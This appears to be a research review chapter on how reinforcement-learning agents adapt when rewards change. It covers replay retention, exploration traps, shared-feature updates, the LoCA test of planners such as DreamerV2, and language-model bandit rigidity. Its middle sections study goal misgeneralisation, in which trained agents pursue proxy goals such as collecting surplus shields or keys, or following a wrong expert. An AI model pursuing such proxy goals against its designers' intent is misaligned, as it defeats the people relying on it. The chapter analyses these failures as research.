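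Shrinking the buffer shortens the delay but can reduce performance. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that performance consistently improved with larger buffers and generally improved when the oldest data were more recent. At a fixed rate of data collection, these two changes conflict because a larger buffer keeps data for longer. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), emptying the buffer at the switch was enough to make DQN, a standard replay-based learner, adapt better than a method that had previously outperformed it.

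An agent that never discards experience averages over its whole history. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simulated learners that spent 2,000 generations in an environment that taught them to violate a rule of conduct. With full replay, they still violated it about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations in a second environment. If every generation contributes equally, the first environment supplied 9% of their experience, so plain averaging predicts a similar rate.

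How much weight do old data deserve? Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the answer for estimating a single number. Let *M* be the size of the change, σ² the variance of the noise, and *n*ₒ and *n*ᶠ the numbers of old and fresh observations. The weight on the old data that minimises the expected squared error is

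(σ²/*n*ᶠ) ÷ (*M*² + σ²/*n*ₒ + σ²/*n*ᶠ).

With 1,000 old observations, 10 fresh ones and a noise variance of 1, the best weight on the old data is about 2% after a change from +1 to −1 (*M* = 2) and about 90% after a change of only 0.1. A plain average gives the old data 99% in both cases, which is badly wrong after the reversal but nearly right after the small change. An agent could apply the formula only if it knew how large the change was and which records came before it. The formula also ignores changes in the policy and the complications of neural networks. Its main prediction still held in Yang and colleagues' robot simulations, where discarding old records helped only after large, lasting changes.

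### The exploration trap

The old action may still return a positive reward after rewards change. Suppose it now returns +0.5, while the other action has improved from −1 to +1. The agent's estimate for the old action settles at 0.5, which is correct, so no prediction error remains. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tries the other action, whose estimate stays at −1. It therefore earns 0.5 less than it could on every trial, indefinitely.

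Random exploration can lead the agent to switch actions, but slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the other action's estimate passes 0.5 after 14 samples. Collecting those samples takes about 280 trials on average if the agent chooses at random on 10% of trials, and about 1,400 if it does so on 2%.

The wait grows much longer if the better reward lies several steps off the agent's usual path. Suppose an agent in a grid has four possible moves and picks one at random 10% of the time, so any particular move it doesn't prefer has a 2.5% chance. If it prefers to turn back at every step of a five-step detour, it completes the detour about once in 100 million attempts.

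For the two-action policy-gradient learner, the gap between the rewards is now 0.5 instead of 2, so the expected delay is four times as long, or about 2,000/η from *p* = 0.999. An individual run can be even slower because, until the agent samples the new action, each reward of +0.5 makes the old action more likely, unless the algorithm subtracts the expected reward.

*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) reports this trap in a trained agent that plays a card game. After the agent had adapted to a weakened version of one card, the card's original rule was restored. The adapted agent was offered the restored card 156 times and never took it. With further training, its preference for the card took 400 to 500 million decisions to recover to about half its former level. The paper compares this to the *hot-stove effect* in human learning, in which a bad experience makes people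 avoid an option and so miss any later improvement.

Combinations of choices are harder still to discover. Another rule change made a card depend on a partner card, and the agent did not learn the new pairing. In another experiment, the researchers forced an agent to take every card of a certain family in half of its training games. They excluded these forced choices from the policy's learning signal, so the agent was not directly trained to imitate them. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* concludes that an agent can learn such a dependence once it holds the first card. This suggests that a lack of experience was at least part of the problem.

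### How shared features spread an update

In the calculations so far, updating the estimate for one action in one state leaves all other estimates unchanged. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update in one state also changes its outputs in others.

For example, suppose an agent collects items in two rooms, A and B. It estimates an item's value as the sum of a weight shared by all items and a weight specific to the room. If it starts from zero and trains equally in both rooms until each estimate is +1, the shared weight becomes 2/3 and each room's weight becomes 1/3. In a third room that the agent has never entered, the room's weight is zero, but the shared weight alone makes the estimate 2/3, so the agent already prefers to collect items there.

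Now every item becomes worth −1, and the agent revisits only room A. Its updates there lower the shared weight and A's own weight by 1 each, which brings the estimate in A to −1. The estimate in room B falls from 1 to 0 without a visit, so half of the correction carries over. The other half doesn't happen until the agent returns to B. If the rewards had changed only in room A, the same transfer would have made a correct estimate in B wrong.

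A small update at state *s* changes the network's output at an unvisited state *s*′ by approximately η × (error at *s*) × *k*(*s*, *s*′). Here *k* is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly the same parameters affect the network's outputs at both states. In the two-room example, *k* is half as large for states in different rooms as for states in the same room. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a corresponding formula for how a policy changes at a state absent from the training data. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the kernel to explain *churn*, the changes that an update causes in a network's outputs at other states.

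Reinforcement learning complicates the rule because the training data and the target values change as the agent learns. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, 2026) derives an exact solution that accounts for both changes and tests the approach on a small deterministic grid. Kernel theory is exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximates the finite networks that agents use.

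Shared parameters can also undermine guarantees about unlearning. Mei and Osband propose a method that suppresses updates from rare, worse-than-average actions, and prove that it converges to the best policy when every state has its own parameters. In their counterexample, where states share parameters but have opposite best actions, the method can settle on an inferior mixture. On images of handwritten digits, a network trained with the method still recovered from bad starting policies faster than one trained with the standard update.

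### What the models leave out

The constant-step calculation uses the same learning rate for good and bad surprises. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, study agents with a separate learning rate for each, plus a tendency to repeat recent choices regardless of their outcomes. After the reversal from +1 to −1, every surprise is bad, so only the learning rate for bad surprises matters. If that rate is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the estimate takes 35 bad rewards to turn negative instead of 7. The tendency to repeat also delays switching. If its strength in their model is 2, then after a long run of identical choices, an agent that values both actions equally still repeats the old one 88% of the time.

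These biases can be useful when rewards are stable. Hoxha and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of 1,000 agents, and the agents consistently evolved to learn faster from good surprises in all but one of the stable environments. The exception was the richest environment, where the two options gave rewards 45% and 95% of the time, and 64% of the simulations produced agents that learned faster from bad surprises.

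The calculations also omit sequences of states, which most tasks involve and which can delay the effect of a changed reward. If an agent updates each state's value only from the next state's estimate, a changed reward at the end of a ten-state path does not affect the first state's estimate until the tenth episode. Other omitted factors could shorten the delay. Some optimisers enlarge updates that have recently been small, which could partly offset the *p*(1 − *p*) slowdown, and an agent with memory may recognise a reversal without changing its parameters.

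Finally, the formulas assume that a network can still learn as well as it did at the start. Lost plasticity would make the real delay longer than the calculated one. If a trained agent shows such an extra delay, that is a reason to check for lost plasticity, but too little exploration could also cause the delay.

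## Trained agents tested without further learning

A frozen policy follows its old strategy throughout a test unless it can adapt from memory. In 2021 and 2022, researchers built several tests of frozen policies in which behaviour that helped in training became useless or harmful. These tests were among the first clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning.

### Shields without monsters

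Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14×14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns +1 for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, which loses a point on contact with one unless it holds a shield. If it does, the contact destroys the monster and one shield. Picking up a shield earns no reward. The agent can hold up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and how many shields it has.

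The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards. Each shield removes one monster, so the agent can never use more than five. The reward rule stays the same throughout, as in the visible-counter version of the 20-item grid. Surplus shields carry no penalty, so an agent that keeps collecting them loses only the apples it could have collected in the same time.

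The researchers trained ten agents on episodes of 25 steps, ten on 100 and ten on 200, each for at least 3 billion steps in total. They discarded the best and worst agent from each group and ran the remaining eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps each. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had hardly ever seen a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

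Too little practice cannot explain the difference, because 3 billion steps amount to 120 million episodes of 25 steps. The 100-step agents also collected fewer shields, even though longer episodes give a shield more time to be useful and so should encourage an agent to collect more. The 25-step agents did not ignore apples, and Shah and colleagues place their behaviour between the intended policy and one that always prefers shields. The averages are better evidence than the clearest videos on the project's website, which they label as cherry-picked and supplement with randomly selected ones.

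### More keys than chests

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports similar over-collection in Keys and Chests, a task Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by picking up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

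After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 mazes, the agent earned much less in the test mazes than in the training mazes. It routinely made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. That mistake is partly perceptual, so a preference for keys over chests does not explain all of the lost reward.

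Reward can also drop because less of it is available in the new mazes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task in a way that avoided this problem. Their chest-rich mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their key-rich mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most 3 chests in either. Agents trained almost entirely on chest-rich mazes still scored poorly in key-rich ones.

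### Following an expert that is wrong

A surplus key or shield only wastes the agent's time. But the sphere-visiting agent described earlier lost reward with every mistake when it followed an *anti-expert*, a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order.

The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a project on imitation. In training, its expert bot disappeared at random moments, so the agent learned both to follow the bot and to remember the route. Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with different bots, using 100 random seeds for each pairing. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far lower than one that moved at random. An agent that did nothing would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1.

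The imitation project had already recorded a case closer to a reversal. A bot followed the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following the bot. In another episode, the bot vanished after a correct demonstration and the agent continued along the correct route alone, so it could remember a correct route. The agent also copied a route that was wrong from the start and repeated it after the bot had gone. These are single episodes, so they do not show how common the behaviour is. In a larger test with two equally good routes, the agent's direction matched the bot's in every circuit completed across 1,000 trials.

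*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal article on the same agent, calls this behaviour unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. The agent could still work out and remember the best route when up to 30% of the bot's movement was noise. But even a noisy expert heads for the right spheres overall, which the anti-expert never does.

Similar agents can learn to experiment. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent learned to follow an expert bot, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the correct route without the bot by testing different ones. When the researchers enlarged the worlds as the agent improved, it never learned to experiment, presumably because following the bot remained easier than exploring alone.

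### Tree Gridworld, where learning never stops

Unlike the frozen agents above, the agent in Tree Gridworld eventually corrected its strategy. Its 10×10 grid starts with ten trees, each worth +1. When *n* trees are standing and *n* is below ten, the chance that a new one appears is

max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) ÷ log 11).

The chance of a new tree appearing is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none. Chopping the last tree therefore delays regrowth far more than chopping any other. If the chance applies at each step, a bare grid stays bare for a million steps on average. The agent ran in 256 copies of the grid at once, but if all were bare, a tree would appear in one of them only about every 3,900 steps. These waits help explain the agent's slow recovery.

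To follow the change in strategy, Shah and colleagues tested snapshots of the policy in grids with a fixed number of trees, where felled trees regrew immediately. They scored each snapshot on a scale where 0 means random behaviour and 1 means chopping as greedily as possible. Around the first peak in reward, the agent pursued trees even when only one to three remained. After the collapse, its score with so few trees fell to nearly zero. It eventually learned to leave trees alone unless at least seven were standing, and by that stage the grids usually held six to nine. The researchers picked this run at random and saw the same pattern in others.

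The researchers recall planning the experiment as a never-ending version of Monster Gridworld, but they could not find an algorithm that reliably learned even to collect shields, so they simplified the environment by removing the shields. In Monster Gridworld itself, early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, until the researchers made the monsters faster.

Because of this tuning, the results show only that the failure can happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. This objection applies less to the anti-expert case because the agent came from a project with a different purpose.

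### Which goal did the agent learn?

Several goals fit the short training episodes in Monster Gridworld. In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about a summer-school discussion, two participants list three that might work about equally well:

- collect shields and apples
- collect shields while monsters exist, and otherwise apples
- collect exactly five shields, then apples.

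In the 200-step test, only the goal "collect shields and apples" predicts that the agent will keep collecting shields after the monsters are gone. The two participants suspect that training favours simpler goals, because a simpler goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings achieve it. A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. Tree Gridworld fits both ideas, since indiscriminate chopping is the simpler policy and the agent learns it first.

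Different parts of an agent may learn different goals. Besides its policy, the CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates value. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the policy took the agent through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

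Sometimes training does not determine which behaviour would be correct. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek gems.

A similar objection applies to the 25-step agents in Monster Gridworld. Training rarely penalised them for preferring shields in general, so they may have lacked evidence against that preference, which is one of the three failures described at the start. If so, the experiment does not show a strategy persisting despite contrary evidence. However, Shah and colleagues point out that the agents earned reward for apples and never for shields.

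Both points can be correct. An agent could have worked out from the rewards that only apples had value in themselves, and by planning from this knowledge it could have switched to apples once the monsters were gone. But the training algorithm adjusted the policy according to what earned more reward in the situations the agent met, where a general preference for shields reduced reward only slightly. To find out whether the preference is hard to correct, an experimenter would have to continue training the 25-step agents on longer episodes and compare them with new agents.

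Even if evidence was missing, these agents kept their skills. With the anti-expert, Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent navigated obstacles skilfully while accumulating penalties, so its skill led to a worse result than doing nothing would have. By contrast, when they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Under their provisional definition, an agent is capable of a task if it can learn to do it well with little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. An agent that keeps its skills should therefore need less retraining than one that has to learn them again.

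### What varied training changes

Varied training can help agents learn to seek the coin rather than the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the very end scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests they collected it only by accident.

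However, the variation in training must include situations where the competing goals call for different actions. The sphere-following agent trained in worlds with different sizes, terrain and obstacles, and with bots of different speeds, but never with a bot that it should not have followed. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* proposes adding noisy experts and experts with other objectives, so that the agent learns when to follow and when to explore alone.

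Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal if too few training levels distinguish the two. Suppose the return in every level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α in average return. If training can end at any policy within ε of the best average return, it may produce this one whenever α is no greater than ε. For example, with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, even a policy that fails completely on every distinguishing level is close enough to the best. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since the network's inductive biases could still favour the intended goal.

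Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In Keys and Chests, and in a maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

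Choosing training levels by the agent's regret, measured here over a whole level, can reduce the share of distinguishing levels needed. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on these levels, so the method selects them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its return is also within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tested avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing.

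The most flexible method, which also edits levels, succeeded at every nonzero share tested in all three environments when it was given the best possible return for each level. Without those values, it used the highest return any agent had achieved so far, and did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely achieve a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the method could underestimate their regret on the levels they most needed to practise.

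These experiments mix the distinguishing levels into a single course of training. If the new evidence comes only in a later stage, agents may keep the goals they learned earlier, as they did in Brown and Young's 2026 maze study.

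## Planning agents and local reward changes

Most of the agents described so far have to revisit a state before they can fully correct what they learned there, but an agent that plans may not need to. A *model-based* agent learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state and the reward for each state and action, and uses these predictions to choose actions. If the reward falls in one place, such an agent could correct that one prediction and recalculate its route from everywhere else. A *model-free* agent learns values or action probabilities directly, so it has no model to recalculate from.

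Neuroscientists use this ability to distinguish planning from habit in people and rodents. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a test for artificial agents, which they named Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

### How the LoCA test works

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 earns a reward of 4 at first and 1 later. Reaching T2 earns 2 throughout, and nothing else earns any reward. An agent that enters a small zone around T1 cannot leave it before the episode ends.

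In the first phase, the agent starts its training episodes all over the environment and learns to head for T1 from nearly everywhere. The reward at T1 then drops without notice, and from that point every training episode starts inside the zone. The agent sees the new reward many times but nothing outside the zone. To adapt, it must change its route in places it has not visited since the drop.

The original version tests the agent in a third phase, in which it again trains everywhere. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause learning, start the agent about midway between the terminals, and record the share of test episodes, *f*ᵢ, in which it reaches T2 in time. If Δ is the number of training steps between tests, then

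LoCA regret = Σ (1 − *f*ᵢ) × Δ.

An ideal planner scores 0. A regret of 2,000 is equivalent to failing every test for 2,000 training steps.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They call an agent adaptive if its average return comes close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases. They no longer score how fast the agent relearns in the third phase, because an agent that sees the whole environment again can relearn without planning.

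The exploration trap described earlier does not affect the second phase, because the agent already knows how to reach T2 and what reward it earns there. But the test is deliberately artificial. Outside it, an agent would usually leave the changed area and collect new experience elsewhere, so an agent that fails the test may still be able to recover.

### Why the best route changes far from T1

In van Seijen and colleagues' 25-by-4 grid, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97. If the agent starts 16 steps from T1 and 8 steps from T2, the discount applies 15 times to the reward at T1 and 7 times to the reward at T2, because the reward comes on the last step.

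| Route | Value before the change | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| To T1 | 4 × 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 2.53 | 1 × 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63 |
| To T2 | 2 × 0.97⁷ ≈ 1.62 | 2 × 0.97⁷ ≈ 1.62 |

Before the change, the agent should take the longer route to T1. Afterwards it should go to T2, so its first move should be different, even though the only reward that changed is 16 steps away.

The same holds for almost every starting state. If T1 is *d* steps further away than T2, it is the better choice before the change when 4 × 0.97ᵈ > 2, which is true up to *d* = 22. After the change, T1 is better only if it is at least 23 steps nearer than T2. Hardly any square in a grid 25 squares long is that much closer to one terminal than to the other.

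### Three planners, one of which adapts

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planners that store their predictions and values in tables. After every step, each planner updates the value of one state. With a one-step model, the update is

*V*(*s*) ← max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)],

where *r* and *p* are the model's predictions of the reward and the next state, and γ is the discount. The planners differ in how far ahead the model predicts and which state they update.

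| Model predicts | State updated | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Chosen at random from all states | Adapts |
| One step ahead | The agent's current state | Fails |
| Two steps ahead | Chosen at random from all states | Fails |

In this grid, 25% of moves went in a random direction. All three planners did about equally well during the 100,000 training steps before the change. In the 50,000 steps after it, only the planner that updated randomly chosen states with a one-step model found the new best policy. Its updates lowered the values of states next to the zone, then those of their neighbours, until T2 looked better from almost everywhere.

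The planner that updated only its current state illustrates the first of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues identify. In the second phase, its current state was always inside the zone, so its values for states outside still reflected a reward of 4. In tests, it mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Presumably it headed towards T1 because of the old values, then turned back at the edge of the zone because of the corrected ones. Its partly corrected strategy therefore earned less than the uncorrected strategy of Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, which carried on to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

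The second failure mode is a model whose predictions depend on the policy the agent followed in training. A two-step model takes only the first action as input, so its prediction also reflects the action the agent usually took next. Because the agent usually headed for T1 in the first phase, the model predicts that after a step towards T2 the agent will step back, and planning never finds a route to T2.

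Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect. When they increased how far ahead a model predicted from one step to two and then five, its LoCA regret rose from about 1,700 to 24,900 and then 34,800. On the same task without the earlier phases, regret fell from about 43,000 to 40,300 and then 34,500. Predicting further ahead helped the agent learn a single task but made it worse at revising what it had learned.

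### Results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

MuZero learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it in 2020 on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 was at the bottom with the car almost at rest. At its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). Its other reported settings had regrets between 2,460 and 6,120. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), but its regret was still far from the ideal of 0.

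Wan and colleagues attribute this result partly to the first failure mode. MuZero calculates a target value for a state when it visits that state, then stores the target and trains on it later. In the second phase, it can replay memories from outside the zone, but their targets were calculated when T1 was worth 4.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 also learn world models, and both can learn them from images. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions each time it acts, whereas DreamerV2 trains a policy on sequences that its model imagines. PlaNet never solved Mountain Car, so Van Seijen and colleagues could not score it. It probably failed because reaching a terminal state took 80 to 120 steps.

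Wan and colleagues therefore used Reacher, in which a simulated two-part arm must hold its tip on a target. They placed two targets in opposite corners, with a one-way boundary around one of them. DreamerV2 trained for a million steps before the reward change and 500,000 after it, and PlaNet for 300,000 and 250,000. The researchers tried 32 combinations of settings for DreamerV2 and 12 for PlaNet. Neither agent adapted to the new rewards, whether it kept its old records or cleared them at the change.

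The two versions failed for different reasons. When its buffer kept all the old records, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1, and the error persisted in the third phase. It stuck with the inferior target even after much longer training across the whole environment. The agent over-generalised despite having ample opportunity to observe the new rewards, a failure mode that Wan and colleagues call interference from the old task.

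With a cleared buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but made wrong predictions everywhere else. Training only on experience from the zone caused catastrophic forgetting, the fourth failure mode.

### Why the age of a record is not enough

Together, interference and forgetting create a dilemma. The agent's old records from near T1 are false, but its old records from elsewhere are still correct, and it cannot replace those correct records while it stays in the zone. Both kinds are equally old, so no rule based on age alone can separate them.

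Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of the second phase. T2 offered a reward of 2, so even a perfect planner using this model would usually choose T1. If the network averaged the records it trained on, a prediction of 2.5 would mean it had equal numbers of old and new records at T1. The prediction would fall below 2 only once the new records outnumbered the old by more than two to one.

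In an 8×8 grid, agents whose buffers had room for 900,000 or 1.8 million records came close to the best possible return soon after the change, then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the early success to new records from the zone outweighing the false ones, and the later decline to the buffer losing useful records from elsewhere. But the larger buffer can't have lost any records, because it had room for every step of the experiment. Dilution is a likelier cause there, since by the end only one record in six came from the first phase. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe this problem separately from forgetting: training on randomly drawn records biases a model towards whatever is most common in the buffer.

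An agent can avoid the dilemma if each update affects only a few states. Wan and colleagues built a planner with a linear model in which states share few features. The planner planned from randomly chosen states it had already visited, and in Mountain Car it came close to the best return after the change, even when half its actions had random effects. A version with neural networks, whose shared parameters spread each update more widely, did not come close to the best return.

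### Local forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' solution is to delete old records only near the places where new ones arrive. The agent first moves at random and trains a network, *f*, to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. For a state *s*, its successor *s*′ and a set of other states *u*, the network minimises

‖*f*(*s*) − *f*(*s*′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖*f*(*s*) − *f*(*u*)‖²)².

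The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second keeps the other states at a total squared distance of about β. The network then stays fixed, and the agent handles each new record as follows:

1. It finds all stored records whose starting states lie within a set distance of the new one.
2. If their number has reached a set limit, it deletes the oldest of them.
3. It adds the new record.

As the agent collects rewards of 1 at T1, records of these rewards replace the records of the old rewards of 4. Records near T2 remain because no new ones are added there.

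PlaNet and DreamerV2 need a modified version because they train on sequences, and deleting single records would leave gaps. The agent keeps the sequence but blanks out the reward of a forgotten state, so the reward model no longer trains on that reward.

Local forgetting worked in every environment tested. In Mountain Car, a simple neural planner adapted with about 30,000 records but failed with an ordinary buffer of 4.5 million. In the 8×8 grid, 25,600 records were enough, or 100 for each combination of position and direction. An ordinary buffer of that size failed, so small size alone does not explain the success. With local forgetting, PlaNet and DreamerV2 also came close to the best return in Reacher, and DreamerV2 did so even when the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1.

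The method depends on random movement reaching enough of the environment to learn which states are close together, which is unlikely in tasks that are hard to explore. If a change in dynamics alters the distances between states, the fixed network's estimates of them will also be wrong. The simple implementation compares each new record with every stored one, which takes more computation as the buffer grows. Reacher also requires little planning ahead, because the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may require better planning as well as better records.

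### Partial models

Alver and colleagues divide the model itself. Their agent also begins with random exploration, but it groups states by the rewards they give instead of by distance. In all their runs, the agent found three groups: T1, T2 and all other states. In the simplest version, each group has its own model and buffer. A more efficient version uses one network with a separate reward output for each group, and one buffer with a list of the records that belong to each group.

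The agent also trains a classifier to detect rewards that do not fit its past experience. When the classifier flags a reward of 1 at T1, the agent identifies which group the reward belongs to and discards that group's old records. It then retrains only that group's model or reward output. In the version that needs less computation, the rest of the world model stays frozen, so new experience at T1 cannot change the prediction for T2. The agent still plans with all the groups, drawing equally from each.

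In Mountain Car, the 8×8 grid and both versions of Reacher, agents with partial models adapted faster than agents with local forgetting. The same pattern held when Alver and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, and when they also made the zone around T1 slippery after the change. Compared with the ordinary agent, separate models took three times as much memory and time, while the lighter version took about the same amount.

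Alver and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs good initial exploration and a good measure of similarity between states. Reward is a convenient measure in LoCA, where each important place has its own value. It would work less well in the 20-item grid, where every item is initially worth +1, so all of them would probably fall into one group. If the items in one corner then lost their value, the agent would discard correct records about all the others.

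### What is known about DreamerV3 and later models

There appears to be no published LoCA test of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, or of any later world model. Alver and colleagues cite the DreamerV3 paper, but they took their Dreamer settings from the earlier DreamerV2 experiments, so their work is not a clear test of DreamerV3. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the PlaNet and DreamerV2 results when discussing local changes. The failures of those older agents do not show how current ones would perform.

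Recent experiments have tested related abilities. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a DreamerV3 agent needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car handled. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changes the reward by altering the speed at which a simulated body should run, and reports failures of a standard Dreamer agent. However, a new target speed affects rewards throughout the task, so the agent does not have to apply what it learns in one place to another.

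Replay still poses a problem for DreamerV3, the main agent in the robot simulations by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier. After a simulated walker's motor strength was permanently halved, the agent averaged a return of 177 with its full buffer and 323 when it trained only on the newest 10,000 records. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026), the benefit of discarding old records again depended on the size of the change. When gravity rose by half, a DreamerV3 agent that kept its records recovered to a return of about 900, while one that discarded them levelled off at about 716. These changes affected the whole body, so they do not test whether DreamerV3 can separate false records from valid ones by location.

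An agent with an accurate world model may still behave wrongly. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3-style agents on a series of tasks without clearing the replay buffer. The world model could still distinguish the rewards of earlier tasks almost perfectly, but the policy had lost the corresponding skills. Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore a lost skill using only imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, while training the policy to imitate the best imagined sequences succeeded in all three. A LoCA test of DreamerV3 would therefore have to check the reward predictions and the policy separately, because the agent could predict the rewards at T1 and T2 correctly and still not change its route.

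## Language-model agents facing hidden reversals

A language model in everyday use has fixed parameters. If it drops a strategy partway through a session, the cause must be the text it has received so far, including its own earlier choices and their outcomes. Tests that reverse the rewards mid-session therefore measure in-context adaptation. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), researchers who claim to have found such adaptation should show that behaviour changes after the shift without parameter updates, compare different ways of managing memory, and show how outdated context can mislead the model.

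The source of an old strategy is harder to identify in a language model than in a grid-world agent. The model may prefer an option because it was rewarded earlier in the session, or its training may have made it tend to repeat choices regardless of the outcomes. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know how the model behaves when the rewards do not change.

### How models choose when rewards are stable

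Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets, X and Y, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials. Before every choice, the model received a list of its earlier choices and their outcomes, and it had to answer with one letter.

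When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models almost always started with planet X and then usually settled on one planet. At the least random sampling setting, each model chose one planet on at least 80% of trials in at least 90% of its runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 changed planets after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

Repeating choices despite losses did not lower the models' rewards in that condition, because any sequence of choices earns about 25 rewards. It also barely lowered them when one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 then earned 73 and 74 rewards at the least random setting, while always choosing the better planet earns 75 on average. Repeating a choice works well if the first choice was good and the odds never change.

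Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, did not produce useful exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini-2.5 changed planets after 51% of losses, but its rewards fell from 74 to 50. Most of the fall probably came from choosing the worse planet more often. Wang and colleagues attribute it to invalid answers, which scored nothing, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, enough to explain a loss of at most two rewards.

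### A reversal task with two planets

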